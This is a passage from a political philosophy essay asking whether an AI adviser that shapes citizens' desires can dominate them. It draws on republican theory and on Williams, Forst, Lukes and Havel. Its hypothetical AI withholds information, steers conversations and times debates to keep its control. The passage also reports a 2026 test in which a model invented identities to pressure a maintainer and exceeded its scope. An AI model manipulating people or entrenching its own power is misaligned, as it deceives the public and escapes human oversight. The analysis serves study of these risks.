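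The AI in the advised country did not describe the options this fairly. Its account of the old ministries was true in every detail but one-sided, and it left some citizens with a mistaken idea of one of their options. That can count as interference on both lists, and so can the AI's silence about the ministries' successes. In the 1996 article, a pharmacist who refuses for no good reason to sell an urgently needed medicine interferes with the patient, even though he has only failed to act. What counts as making a choice worse depends on what the chooser could normally expect, and people expect a fair account from an adviser they have relied on for twenty years.

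The 1996 list handles the neighbour better. It requires distinguishing rational from non-rational influence, which is often hard, but without that distinction a theory of freedom can explain little about conditioning.

We may not need to settle whether changing a desire counts as interference to conclude that an AI dominates people. An AI that nearly everyone consults could start lying to them tomorrow. Lying is interference on every version of the list, so the AI has the capacity to interfere whether or not it ever uses it. Unless something checks its power to mislead people, the AI dominates them, even if all its influence so far has been innocent.

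### Domination that nobody notices

According to Pettit's 2026 paper, people can be dominated without knowing it or minding it. Someone who learns years later that they were in another's power will recognise that they were not fully free at the time. But the dominating party must know about its power. Someone who doesn't know they have the means to interfere can't decide to use them, so Pettit says they have only a "material power" and do not yet dominate anyone.

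This makes the AI's knowledge more important than the citizens' knowledge. The AI in the advised country wants to keep control and chooses what to mention. If it also knows that it could mislead people or change their votes, it meets Pettit's condition. Suppose instead that an AI had picked up a habit of praising automated energy policy because users responded well, and had no idea that this affected elections. Support for taking back control might still fall to 2%, but that AI would not dominate anyone by influencing votes. (This assumes that an AI can know things and act as an agent in the relevant sense, which some philosophers dispute.)

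The citizens' contentment is therefore weak evidence that they are free. Under what Pettit calls the eyeball test, people have enough protection if they can look others in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. The test concerns the reasons people have, whatever they feel, because someone can be afraid of a person who has no power over them or at ease with one who could ruin them. It covers only what Pettit calls the basic liberties, the choices that matter most for living well in a given society, such as where to live, what to say and how to manage one's own affairs.

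Niko Kolodny thinks that republicans have misidentified what is wrong with domination. As Pettit describes his view, people object above all to having a lower standing than another person, which Kolodny calls subordination. The other person may have power over them, have more power than they do in general, or enjoy more regard for no good reason. But subordination occurs only if people register the difference. The stronger party can do so by exercising its power or welcoming having it, and the weaker party can do so by submitting, which means feeling afraid of what the stronger might do or grateful that it has behaved well.

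Pettit illustrates the disagreement with Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, in which the law and culture of the time give Torvald power over his wife, Nora. Pettit argues that if the problem is subordination, Torvald could solve it by having only goodwill towards Nora and perhaps regretting his legal power. A republican would say that Nora remains dominated until the law changes.

Kolodny also holds that only natural persons can subordinate anyone, so the AI could not. (He says that a state can't either, although its officials can.) Without that restriction, whether the AI subordinates a citizen depends on how she sees it. A citizen who thinks of it as a convenient reference work hasn't registered any greater power, but one who is thankful that it governs gently has, because gratitude for the kind use of power counts as submission. The two theories therefore disagree most sharply about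 a citizen who doesn't notice the AI's power. Pettit can call her dominated, while on Kolodny's account nobody has made her an inferior.

### Three readings of arbitrary power

Whether the AI dominates anyone depends on whether something checks its power, and republicans disagree about which checks are good enough. Pettit says he uses "arbitrary" to mean something like "unchecked", without moral overtones. But a check could consist of rules, control by the people subject to the power, or something that forces the power to serve their interests. An AI that can change what people want is a problem for all three kinds of check.

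*Domination*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains the political theorist Frank Lovett's view that power is arbitrary when no effective and widely known rules, procedures or goals constrain it. Lovett imagines a ruling group that writes down its own privileges and lets independent judges enforce them. The rules favour the group, but its subjects can predict what it will do, and Lovett thinks this reduces their domination. He suggests that apartheid might have stopped being domination if its officials had kept strictly to explicit rules, though it would still have been oppressive.

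The AI can't escape Lovett's definition of domination just by changing what people want, because the definition doesn't refer to their wishes. But the rules may still allow the AI to keep changing what people want. A law might forbid the AI to lie and require it to begin each answer with whatever users find most helpful. The AI could obey this law, and judges could confirm that it had, while support for taking back control fell from 60% to 2%. The legislators who could tighten the law also answer to voters who get their advice from the AI.

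Pettit's later work requires that the people subject to a power control it. Moen (2023), in *Republican Freedom and Liberal Neutrality*, reports that Pettit now prefers the word "uncontrolled" to "arbitrary", partly because even rules can go against people's interests. In Pettit's example, you give someone the key to your alcohol cupboard and tell them to return it only at twenty-four hours' notice. If they refuse to return it tonight, they interfere with you but don't dominate you, because they are following your instructions. They would dominate you if they refused out of spite, or even kindness, rather than because you had told them to.

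Suppose that the friend who holds the key spends many evenings persuading you to lengthen the notice, first to a week and then to a year, and you agree each time. Your friend still does only what you have asked, but has helped to decide what you ask for. The same problem arises with the advised country. A theory that relies on people's instructions needs a criterion for when an instruction is really theirs.

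Pettit's earlier view was that power is arbitrary unless something forces it to track the interests of the people subject to it, and some republicans think he should have kept that view. In *The Determinacy of Republican Policy*, Pettit specifies that he means the interests people are ready to avow, which may differ from the ones they ought to avow. The tracking must be forced because power might otherwise match people's interests by luck, or because their interests have changed to suit the power. If an AI persuades people to support a policy it already intended to follow, the policy matches their avowed interests, but nothing has forced the AI to track them. We can therefore call the AI's power arbitrary on the earlier view, provided we know that the AI would have kept to its policy if people had gone on objecting.

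It is less clear what anyone could do about it. Pettit considers a society in which a shared religious belief supports husbands' domination of their wives, and people are not ready to avow an interest in ending it. He still calls this domination, but concludes that the state "is not authorized to act", because it too must track the interests that its citizens avow. By the same reasoning, a good republican government in the advised country might have to leave the AI in charge. The AI may still dominate people, but if it shapes the interests they avow, it takes away reformers' authority to intervene.

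Some theorists avoid this result by defining interests independently of what people say. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if interests depend on what people actually value, a theory can't count brainwashed slaves who value their slavery as dominated. Cécile Laborde therefore defines interests by what people have reason to value, and Ian Shapiro by what someone needs to live as a normal adult in a modern democracy. Michael Thompson, who draws on Marx, treats shaping people's values as itself a form of domination. Laborde's and Shapiro's accounts can count the slaves as dominated, but they face the same charge of paternalism as Lukes's real interests.

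### A veto that hardly anyone wants to use

Suppose that from the twentieth year onwards, the advised country's citizens have a veto that lets a simple majority end the AI's control of land and energy in any year. The ballot is secret, the count is honest, and the AI would hand over power if it lost. In the first year, 60% of citizens would have used such a veto, but now 2% would, because the AI's advice has changed their minds. Do they control the AI?

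The 2% figure alone does not show that the citizens have lost control. As Moen explains, Pettit asks only for "virtual control", which means that people can get on with their own affairs as long as they are ready to act when "the red lights go on". He judges how much control they have by how disposed they are to resist what they see as abuses of power, and by how far this disposition inhibits the people in charge. The poll measures only how many citizens want to use the veto now, not how many would want to if the AI did something they hated.

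Suppose the AI announces a plan to flood an inhabited valley for a reservoir. Support for the veto jumps from 2% to 70% in a week, and the AI drops the plan because it expects to lose the next vote. These citizens have real control over the AI, no matter how content they were before.

But the AI might have kept the plan and spent the months before the vote talking to people about drought. It needs only to bring support down from 70% to just below half. If it can do this whenever it likes, it never has to give up a plan because people object. In Simpson's summary of Pettit, you control another agent's power if you have the influence to determine its direction. The voters have that influence over the AI, but it can also direct how they vote. They still have a legal veto, but their use of it depends on the AI's restraint, much as the slave's freedom to act depends on his master's kindness.

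Persuading voters isn't domination in itself, and politicians do it before every election. If the AI showed people accurate rainfall figures and they decided the country needed the reservoir, they exercised their control by choosing not to veto it. If the AI misled them about the rainfall, it interfered with their vote on any of Pettit's lists. If it gradually wore down their attachment to the valley by non-rational means, that is interference on the 1996 list but probably not on the later one. Whether changing a desire counts as interference therefore helps decide whether the voters are a genuine check.

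Even if the AI gave accurate figures this time, the voters were still relying on its goodwill if it could have invented them without anyone finding out. To avoid depending on that goodwill, they would need independent hydrologists, rival advisers or some penalty for misleading the public. Capasso argues that a digital nudge can dominate people if they have no way to check it and counter its influence, and that critics who worry only about hidden nudges have missed this. An AI that openly announced its wish to stay in charge would give people a useful warning, but they would still need the means to act on it.

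Pettit's test for people who lose a public decision also applies to the remaining 2%. In his 2026 paper, he imagines someone who learns that the state will build a prison in their backyard. In a good system, that person has reason to think the decision was just tough luck, and not necessarily the work of a hostile will. The system can pass this test even if some officials were hostile, provided it would have reached the same decision without their hostility. For the 2%, losing the vote was tough luck if the public would have kept the AI even without its efforts to stay in charge. Whether the public would have done so is almost the same unknown as Dahl's p₂, the probability that people would have behaved as they did without the AI's influence. Republicans can avoid estimating it when they ask what the AI is able to do to people, but it is harder to avoid when public opinion is the only check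 on the AI.

### Whether the theory finds domination everywhere

Critics object that if an unused capacity to interfere is enough for domination, far too much counts as domination. Marilyn Friedman, whose objection the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, points out that a strong person could always overpower a weaker one, and that a gifted talker could talk gullible people out of their savings. A carer could infect a patient's wound instead of cleaning it. Friedman would count only actual or attempted arbitrary interference as domination. Shapiro gives the example of a playground bully who could beat up any of the smaller children but is known to beat up only the black ones. It seems wrong that he dominates the white children just as much.

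Gerald Gaus gives a more extreme case, which *Freedom as non-domination, robustness, and distant threats* discusses at length. A former Soviet general in Ukraine keeps a battery of nuclear missiles in working order as a hobby. He never fires one, and hardly anyone knows about him. Gaus complains that, on the republican view, he himself becomes freer on the day the general gives them up.

Friedman's gifted talker most resembles the AI, and republicans have a fair reply. They care about what someone can do with impunity. A swindler faces prosecution for fraud, and a cruel carer faces the law on abuse. These laws deter interference without making it impossible. If this is right, an AI dominates people if it can mislead them without consequences, not merely because it is persuasive. An investigator could ask what would happen to the AI if it misled a million people before a vote, and who would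 find out.

M. Victoria Costa objects that, under Friedman's alternative, a woman who avoids her husband's interference by flattering him or staying out of his way would no longer count as dominated. Republicans can say that the bully dominates all the smaller children and commits a further wrong by beating some of them.

Lovett would exclude the general by limiting domination to social relationships, in which people take account of each other when they decide how to act. *Distant threats* rejects this limit because people may be in the power of someone they know nothing about. It accepts that the general dominates everyone within range, and takes this as a sign that the world lacked a safeguard it should have had. In the advised country, the citizens talk to the AI every day but don't know that it wants anything, so they never adjust their behaviour to please it. A strict version of Lovett's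 limit might therefore leave out influence that people can't see.

Simpson takes the objection furthest. A slave might have three kindly masters, any two of whom could overpower him together. Even if none of them wants to, Simpson argues, the slave is still dominated because he depends on their joint goodwill. The people around us could always gang up on us too, so by this argument nobody could ever be free in the republican sense. Pettit replies that an existing agent that can interfere is different from the mere possibility that such an agent might form. A crowd with no common plan isn't yet an agent with power over anyone. That reply is plausible for crowds, but it helps little in the advised country, where a single system with a single goal already talks to nearly everyone.

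### Whether republicans must shape desires too

Simpson also notes that, in Pettit's theory, citizens are safe from their government only as long as they have a "resistive culture", a general readiness to protest, disobey and in the end revolt. An AI that makes people content weakens the attitude that is supposed to protect them. But if freedom depends on that attitude, somebody may have to cultivate it, which would also shape what people want.

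*The Republican Dilemma* (Moen, 2020) argues that this forces Pettit to choose between two versions of his theory. If citizens need only virtual control, the theory supports the same institutions as the simpler view that freedom is the absence of prevention. The more demanding version needs citizens who actively search for abuses of power and monitor one another. Many people would rather do other things, so the state would have to change their preferences through social norms, nudges and civic education, and could then no longer be neutral between different ideas of a good life. Moen quotes the American revolutionary Benjamin Rush, who wanted to "convert men into republican machines". He concludes that the more demanding ideal looks unsuitable for guiding policy in a modern society, although critics can still use it to criticise citizens' lack of political engagement.

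Pettit rejects the stronger ideal. He argues that forcing people to be virtuous would cause more domination than it prevented, and that officials behave better when the public trusts them. Yet he and Lovett have written that republican freedom requires "a fairly robust program of civics education", so even his moderate version shapes what people want to some extent. The advised country's AI could then make the awkward argument that if a school may teach children to value their liberty, an AI may teach them to value being well looked after.

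Republicans can answer that the public controls the school. Parents can complain about the curriculum and voters can change it, whereas nobody in the advised country decides what the AI emphasizes. This answer fits Pettit's theory best, but it is partly circular, because the voters who approve of the curriculum learned their politics from an earlier version of it.

They can also point to how the teaching affects the teacher's own power. Good civics lessons make people readier to challenge the authorities, including those who run the schools, whereas the AI's advice makes people less ready to challenge the AI. Researchers could test for this difference by giving former pupils evidence of wrongdoing by the school authorities, giving the AI's users similar evidence about the AI, and comparing how many in each group were willing to act. Moen's point would survive even a clear result, because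 a republican who objects that the AI has made people less ready to resist has to believe that this readiness is worth having, even for citizens who would rather spend their time on other things.

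## When power produces its own acceptance

The British philosopher Bernard Williams thought that when a power teaches people to approve of it, perhaps through civics lessons, their approval can do nothing to justify that power. He argued this by asking how people had come to accept the reasons their rulers gave them, so he did not have to say what they really wanted or where their true interests lay.

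### Williams's critical theory principle

Williams (2005), in *In the Beginning Was the Deed*, follows Thomas Hobbes in holding that the first task of politics is to secure order, safety and trust. A state that terrorises some of its own subjects adds to the insecurity it is supposed to end. Williams therefore argues that a state must be able to justify its power to each person it coerces, a requirement he calls the Basic Legitimation Demand. The state's own success does not count as a justification. The Spartans did not try to meet this demand for the Helots, an enslaved people within their borders whom they openly regarded as enemies. In at least one period, Spartan officials renewed a declaration of war on the Helots when they took office. Most states instead tell the people they coerce that it would be wrong to fight back. Williams thinks a state that makes this claim owes them a justification,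 whether or not anybody asks for one.

Coercive power can drill people into accepting it, so they may never question it. Williams therefore proposes what he calls the critical theory principle, that accepting a justification for power "does not count if the acceptance itself is produced by the coercive power" being justified. He thinks the principle is sound but that it is hard to decide what "produced by" means. He regards women's acceptance of sexist justifications as an easy case.

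Williams (2002), in *Truth and truthfulness*, gives a longer version. Suppose one group has more power than another and tells a story that justifies the difference. If the weaker group generally believes the story, and the basic cause of their belief is the stronger group's power, then their acceptance does not make the arrangement legitimate, and to that extent the arrangement is unjust. The stronger group may believe the story too, and may never have set out to manipulate anyone.

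Williams imagines a religious hierarchy whose members all believe the same false picture of the world. He allows that nobody there may be treating anybody unjustly, even though their beliefs are false. Whether the hierarchy is unjust depends on why the people at the bottom believe that picture.

The two versions of the principle give different results for the advised country. The AI has coercive power there if the courts enforce its decisions on land and energy, but the citizens came to accept its control through its advice, which forced nobody to do anything. Read strictly, the 2005 version does not discount their acceptance, because coercive power did not produce it. That would be a strange result. A king who controlled both the army and the church could have priests preach obedience to the army, and the resulting acceptance would hardly count in his favor just because sermons are not coercive.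 The 2002 version avoids the problem because it refers to the stronger party's power in general.

Even so, Williams bases the 2002 version on the idea that coercion cannot make itself legitimate, and he adds that some ways of forming beliefs are "simply coercive". His crude cases are the conditioning, propaganda and drugs of *Brave New World* and *1984*. An adviser who chooses which true things to mention first does something much milder.

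### Telling indoctrination from schooling

Williams knew that all beliefs have causes. Rejecting a belief merely because of where it came from is a mistake, known as the genetic fallacy, since a child can learn a true fact from a liar. Showing that somebody's power caused the belief is not enough to reject it either. Many pupils are in class only because they have to be, and a good teacher replaces that compulsion with other powers of persuasion. Williams calls much successful education "a benign form of seduction". Like Rosen, he thinks a critic cannot explain a belief just by showing that it benefits the rulers.

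Williams's own test is whether people would give up the belief if they properly understood how they came to hold it. He imagines people at the bottom of a hierarchy who have always thought it just, then realise they think so only because members of the ruling group, whom he calls the instructors, taught them to. The instructors' authority to teach this comes from the hierarchy, so they are qualified to vouch for it only if it is already just. They would probably believe in their authority even if the hierarchy were unjust. The people at the bottom now have no reason to accept what they were taught, and the teaching looks like a method of control. Williams thinks they can fairly say that the arrangement was always unjust, even when they accepted it.

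Pupils can reflect in this way on their geography lessons and still have reason to believe what they were taught. Teachers have no obvious motive for saying that the Nile flows north unless it does, and pupils learn roughly how they could check.

Williams points out a difficulty with his test. People have to judge the history of their beliefs by some standard. If they rely only on what they already believe, almost any belief will pass, but if a critic applies an entirely foreign standard, the result merely reflects the critic's opinion. He therefore proposes that people start from their present beliefs and criticise them step by step, and he notes that an outside influence often prompts this. In the advised country, someone would have to tell the citizens that the AI wants to keep control. Until then, they have little reason to wonder why it talks about the old ministries as it does.

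Williams also grants that a reasonable person could think every effective social order depends on some mystification. He hopes this is false. If it is true, every government fails his test to some extent, and a critic would have to show that the AI fails it more badly than the ministries did.

### Forst on power and reasons

In *Noumenal Power*, the political philosopher Rainer Forst (2015) defines power as A's capacity to motivate B to think or do something that B would not otherwise have thought or done. Forst acknowledges that this is close to Dahl's definition, but he adds that A exercises power by changing what B takes to be a reason. He calls power "noumenal" because it operates in thought. It includes persuasion as well as coercion, since a good speaker gives an audience a reason to agree much as a gunman gives his victim a reason to obey. A kidnapper whose threats no longer frighten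 anyone has lost his power, although he can still kill. Guards who handcuff a man and carry him away are using force, which Forst distinguishes from power because the man himself does nothing.

Forst counts any reason that people in fact see as a justification, even a terrible one, and his definition leaves open whether a given use of power is good or bad. He hopes this avoids Lukes's conclusion that people will always argue about what power is. Susen (2018), in *The Seductive Force of ‘Noumenal Power’*, doubts that any definition can do this. Forst answers that the arguments begin later, when people have to decide which kinds of power they can justify.

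By Forst's definition, the AI exercised power over every citizen whose mind it changed in the way it intended. He explicitly counts withholding important information to steer someone as an exercise of power. But a good teacher also exercises power over her pupils, so this alone doesn't show that the AI did anything wrong.

Forst calls an unequal relationship domination when nobody can give a justification for it that free and equal people could share, and when it lasts because something has closed off the reasons people might use against it. The relationship then seems legitimate, natural or impossible to change. In political domination, as he defines it, people live under rules that lack such a justification, and they also lack institutions where they could challenge those rules and work out better ones.

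Forst's argument here relies only on the claim that people have a right to demand justifications from those who rule them, not on Lukes's idea of real interests. Forst also cares about whether people count as equals in giving and judging reasons, whereas Pettit asks how securely their choices are protected. Forst would object to a ruler who never had to explain a law, even if the laws were mild and the ruler could never interfere with anyone's private choices.

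### Lukes's reply

In *Noumenal power*, Lukes (2018) agrees that power is a relation between agents, but thinks Forst is wrong to insist that they exercise it intentionally, because people secure compliance in many other ways. Lukes also thinks that Forst overstates the role of reasoning and neglects emotion. Power can bypass conscious awareness when it works through assumptions that a culture takes for granted, or through what Lukes calls occlusion, which keeps certain thoughts from coming up. It can also work through signals that mimic reasons.

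In *Noumenal power revisited*, Forst (2018) replies by discussing an official whom people obey without his doing anything. Forst says the official is exercising power if he knows this and relies on it. If he doesn't know, he has power, and it has effects, but he isn't exercising it. On emotion, Forst argues that fear includes a thought about the world, since a frightened person usually knows what she is afraid of. He accepts that people often can't tell why they find a reason convincing, and he counts occlusion as noumenal power because it also works on people's minds.

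This answers Lukes by making the theory very broad. Take the man whose AI brought up politics only when he was tired, until he found self-government a tiresome subject. Lukes would say that the AI bypassed his reasoning. Forst would say that it gave him a reason, that the subject is tiresome, in a way he couldn't see. They agree that the AI had power over him, and I doubt the difference in description matters much. Their disagreement about intention matters more, because an AI might influence millions of people without intending to. Forst would call that influence, not an exercise of power.

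### Thompson and the standards people reason with

Williams and Forst both rely on people's ability to step back and examine a justification. Michael Thompson worries about the standards people would use to examine it. In *The two faces of domination in republican political theory* (2018), he distinguishes two kinds of domination, which he finds in Machiavelli and Rousseau. In extractive domination, someone can draw a surplus benefit from other people or from a shared resource. In constitutive domination, a community's norms, institutions and values shape how its members reason, so that they come to see the power over them as legitimate.

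The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a worker who takes whatever meaningless job is available because her self-respect depends on not being a "slacker". Nobody has to threaten or deceive her. If someone asked her to examine her belief in hard work, she might do so conscientiously and conclude that only a slacker would give it up.

Thompson thinks republicans overlook cases like the worker's. In *Reconstructing republican freedom* (2013), he argues that Pettit's idea of domination as arbitrary interference suits the institutions of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries better than modern ones, in which control is routine and built into whole systems. The worker will still turn up for work even if her employer can't interfere with her on a whim, as a master can with his servant.

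*Two Spheres of Domination* (2015) offers republicans an answer. It argues that freedom includes the power to add one's own perspective to the norms and values behind public debate, and so to partly reshape them. A republican can therefore object to norms that people have no means of changing. The worker is a harder case if she has the means but sees no need to use them.

Thompson's idea also needs a limit, because every community shapes how its members reason, including communities that teach them to question authority. One possible limit is to require that somebody benefit from the shaping, as the worker's employer does, though it is often hard to say who benefits. The encyclopedia also mentions the political theorist Sharon Krause, whose mother told her to take smaller, more "ladylike" steps. Her mother followed the same rule and gained nothing obvious by passing it on.

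### The greengrocer's poster

All these theories are easiest to apply to people who believe in the arrangement they live under. *The Power of the Powerless* (1978), an essay by the Czech playwright and dissident Václav Havel, describes a man who complies without believing. He is a greengrocer in communist Czechoslovakia, and among the onions and carrots in his window he puts a poster that head office delivered with the vegetables. It says "Workers of the world, unite!" He is indifferent to the message and displays it because everyone does and because refusing could get him into trouble.

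Havel reads the poster as a message to the greengrocer's superiors and to possible informers that he is obedient and wants to be left in peace. The man would be ashamed to display a sign saying that he was afraid. The slogan helps to hide his fear, partly even from himself, because he can always ask what is wrong with the workers of the world uniting. In Havel's view, people like him don't have to believe the official lies, but they must "live within a lie", and by doing so they keep the system going.

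Williams's principle hardly applies here, because the greengrocer never accepted the justification, and the regime can't point to his poster as a sign of consent. Lukes's account of shaped wants also fits poorly, since the man wants a quiet life, as he might under any government. Forst can explain his compliance more easily, because the prospect of trouble gives him a reason to put the poster up.

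Forst discusses a similar case from the American political scientist Clarissa Hayward. Federal housing policy in the United States once directed public investment towards all-white neighbourhoods, so a white buyer who wanted a state-backed mortgage had to buy in one, even if he rejected racism. Hayward concludes that this power worked regardless of what people thought. Forst replies that the buyers must still have accepted something, perhaps that nobody could change the rules or that following them was best for their families. He is right, but accepting that a rule exists is different from accepting that it is fair. Williams's principle concerns only the second kind of acceptance, which neither the reluctant buyer nor the greengrocer need have given.

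The difference affects what could end the arrangement. Lukes (2018), in *Guilt-Tripping the Greengrocer*, finds two accounts of power in Havel's essay. In the first, everybody is both a victim and a supporter of the system, and people can break it by telling the truth. The greengrocer already knows enough to take the poster down. In the second, communist rule is an extreme version of modern consumer society, and Lukes thinks the powerless would then have no prospect of overcoming it. Like the people in the second account, sincere believers have no private truth to reveal. If a dissident urged a contented citizen of the advised country to stop living a lie, she would not know what he meant.

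### The advised country with and without an argument

Suppose that the advised country argues about the AI for twenty years. Newspapers campaign to bring back the ministries, engineers publish rival forecasts, and parliament holds hearings at which the AI answers every question about its record, though nobody thinks to ask what it wants. Now suppose instead that the press is just as free, but the subject never comes up because the AI steers people to a more interesting topic whenever a conversation drifts towards who should run the power stations. The vote in the twentieth year is a formality. In both versions, 98% of voters leave the AI in charge.

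Williams's test can give different results for different citizens of the arguing country. A woman who made up her mind by comparing the engineers' forecasts might keep her opinion after learning what the AI wanted, while her brother, who had the AI summarise the hearings for him, might not keep his. The open argument makes people more likely to have reasons of their own but doesn't guarantee it, so the answer depends on how many voters are like the brother.

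In the silent country there may be hardly any belief to test. Williams considers this possibility in writing about *Brave New World*, whose managers have dulled reflection so thoroughly that their subjects may never wonder whether the system is just. He thinks a version of his principle condemns such a system, though he would not call it false consciousness, because so little consciousness is involved. The AI did something similar, though more gently, when it kept changing the subject. If people had lost interest on their own, the principle would give no grounds for blaming the AI. But the Basic Legitimation Demand would still apply. If a court fines a farmer for draining a field that the AI wanted to keep wet, the state owes her a justification even if she never thinks to ask for one.

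Citizens of either country would also find it harder to begin Williams's reflection than the people he imagines would, because those people can see that their instructors are better off than they are. The AI has no mansions or servants, and its one clear advantage is the control that everyone has agreed to let it keep.

Thompson could find constitutive domination in both countries. Twenty years of loud debate might be entirely about bills and power cuts, because the AI has taught both sides to judge a government by its efficiency. The debate would count as evidence against him only if somebody argued that people should govern themselves even if they do it less well, and others listened.

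Havel's greengrocer would not need to feign agreement in either version, since nobody punishes dissent and he could vote against the AI in secret. But Havel also thought that open competition for power stops ideology from losing touch with reality. The arguing country has that safeguard, whereas in the silent country competition is legal but nobody takes part.

Forst's test is the most likely to give different answers for the two countries. In the arguing country, people demand and get justifications, and can end the arrangement if they are not satisfied. If free and equal people could also accept the arrangement, the AI has exercised power over them without dominating them. The AI's silence about its own aim counts against this conclusion, because the hearings left out a reason that many voters would have wanted to weigh. In the silent country, the AI's control seems natural and nobody has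 to defend it. Forst allows that acceptance can close off reasons as effectively as threats can, so he could call this domination if the arrangement lacks a proper justification. One objection is that citizens still have the right to object, but Forst says that people also need the actual power to question a justification, and citizens to whom the question never occurs have little of that power.

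This gives the AI a way to do better on Forst's test. If it can predict how a national debate will end, it can encourage one whenever it expects to win. The hearings would be real and citizens could speak freely at them, but the AI would choose when the debate took place. Forst would then have to ask whether citizens could also have started the debate in a year when the AI expected to lose.

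## Whether an AI can be the one who dominates

An AI that picks the year for a national debate seems to be an agent with a plan. Lukes and Pettit both hold that only agents have power over people. If the AI in the advised country isn't an agent, they have to look for a dominator elsewhere or conclude that there isn't one.

### Lukes on machines and algorithms

In the 2025 preface that Circus Bazaar published, Lukes connects his refusal to attribute power to "machines or algorithms" with two features of how we talk about power. We hold powerful people responsible for what they do, and we assume that their power advances their interests. He declines to predict how AI will change power, but observes that it favours people with the expertise to use it.

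Lukes bases the claim that AI models are not agents on *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), by Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, which compares large models to markets, bureaucracies and print. A market price summarises what millions of buyers and sellers know, though no one person compiled it. A large model similarly summarises an enormous body of human writing, and lets people rearrange it. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants. Agents, by contrast, perceive a changing world, build models of it, revise those models as evidence comes in, and set themselves new goals. Farrell and colleagues argue that large models only sample and generate text and images, that they have no conception of truth and falsity, and that making them bigger will not change this. They accept that some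 future artificial system could be an agent, since human brains are capable of agency.

Farrell and Shalizi (2026) repeat in *AI as Social Technology* that it is a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. Lukes adds the requirement of independent judgement, by which he means the ability to stand back from a custom and ask whether it is moral. He thinks AI models lack this ability.

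Lukes can't accept all of this argument, because Farrell and colleagues count bureaucracies as social technologies, and he attributes power to collective agents. A tax ministry compresses information about millions of people, as Farrell and colleagues describe, but it also makes decisions, and taxpayers can sensibly complain that it has them in its power. So a social technology can also be an agent. Farrell and colleagues could answer that people merely talk about states as if they were agents, but that would exclude much of the power Lukes wants to study.

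His requirement of moral judgement also seems too strict. A slave-owner who could not tell a moral rule from a local custom would still dominate their slaves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following Lovett, requires only that a dominator be able to act intentionally on the basis of beliefs and desires.

### What AI systems did in 2026

One argument against AI agency, that models only summarise what people have written, has become harder to defend. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), quotes the mathematician Alpöge, who guided Anthropic's AI towards a proof until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Mathematicians had looked for that proof since 1859, so the AI can't have found it by summarising their work. Farrell and colleagues could reply that a proof-checking program supplied the standard of truth and that a human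 chose the problem. That is a fair point about goals, but they would still be conceding that a model working with a checker can discover things nobody knew.

AI systems also stick to an aim for longer than they used to. METR, which evaluates them, reported in November 2026 that public models succeed about half the time on some tasks that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's model Mythos 5 on a cybersecurity exercise, which gives evidence of how an AI treats people who are in its way. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the model invented online identities without being told to and used them to press the maintainer of a real software project to accept harmful code, but a human reviewer refused. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine runs out of 43 in which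 Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access and switched off the cyber safeguards Anthropic uses in its public models.

If a human contractor had done this, everyone would say he acted intentionally. The model had an aim, formed a view about what might sway a particular person, and chose a method that its instructions didn't mention. This satisfies Lovett's condition, unless beliefs and desires require something more, such as consciousness.

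The incident is weak evidence that the model has goals of its own, because AISI had set the task it was trying to complete. But a dominator may not need its own goals. A mercenary paid to hold a village, for example, has the villagers in his power. The incident also doesn't show that the model had power over the maintainer, who could refuse and did. Because the testers had created unusual conditions, the rate of nine runs in 43 is a poor guide to how often a model would behave like this elsewhere.

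It is also unclear whether an AI counts as one agent or many. The advised country's AI holds a million conversations at once, and no single conversation could swing a vote. Republican theorists have a similar problem deciding when a crowd dominates someone. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a professor whose students could drive him out of the classroom if they all chose to. He can ignore the possibility because no student has reason to expect the others to join in. It also describes a homeless man who walks into an expensive restaurant to use the toilet, where the diners can count on one another and on the staff to make him leave. Lovett calls the diners a "latent team", a group that has already solved the problem of acting together or is about to.

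Copies of an AI would be a latent team, even if they never communicated, if each wanted to keep control of land and energy and could count on the others to want it too. They would not be a team if they merely had the same slight bias towards automated policy, because a shared preference alone does not make a group a team.

### Whether it knows its own power

The behaviour of Mythos 5 also tests Pettit's condition that a dominator must know about its power. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the exercise in simulation and read the model's reasoning. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated characters in the test. But it also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said that an attack would harm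 real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

Whether the AI knew what it was doing to people depends on what counts as knowing. It could often say what it was doing when asked, but that knowledge often didn't show up in the reasoning that led it to act. The same can happen in humans. A factory owner may tell himself every morning that his workers could easily find other jobs, yet admit under oath that they couldn't, and most people would say he knew all along.

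Pettit's reason for the condition, that nobody can decide to use a power they are unaware of, supports them. The factory owner has the information and could use it whenever he liked. By the same reasoning, the advised country's AI knows its power if, when deciding what to say, it can use the fact that its advice moves votes. An accurate answer to an auditor who asked about this influence would be some evidence that it can, but not proof, because the question might have led the AI to work out something it had never considered in conversations about electricity bills.

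### The dead legislator's automatons

Even an AI with no beliefs or desires might leave people in much the same position as a master would. Blunt (2015), in *On the Source, Site, and Modes of Domination*, provides a basis for this idea by asking where the power in any case of domination comes from and where it is arbitrary. A robber's power comes from his gun and a slave-owner's from the institution of slavery. In both cases the power is arbitrary in the dealings between two people, because the victim depends on what the other decides to do next.

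Blunt then gives the robber an accomplice. The robber announces his rule, "your money or your life", and the accomplice promises to hit him with a rubber cosh if he shoots anyone who has paid. The victim can now predict what will happen. Lovett holds that power is not arbitrary when its rules are known and reliably enforced, so on his view the robber no longer dominates the victim. Blunt finds this absurd, because the victim had no say in the rule. He concludes that a system of power can be arbitrary even when everyone who applies its rules does so faithfully. A university official who turns away members of a religious minority because the law requires it has no discretion, so Blunt calls her an agent of domination rather than a dominating agent.

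Lovett insists that domination requires a master. He imagines an island with a slavery law, where the slave-owners all realise that slavery is wrong and leave permanently. The law still exists, but nobody is left to use it, so the people on the island are no longer dominated.

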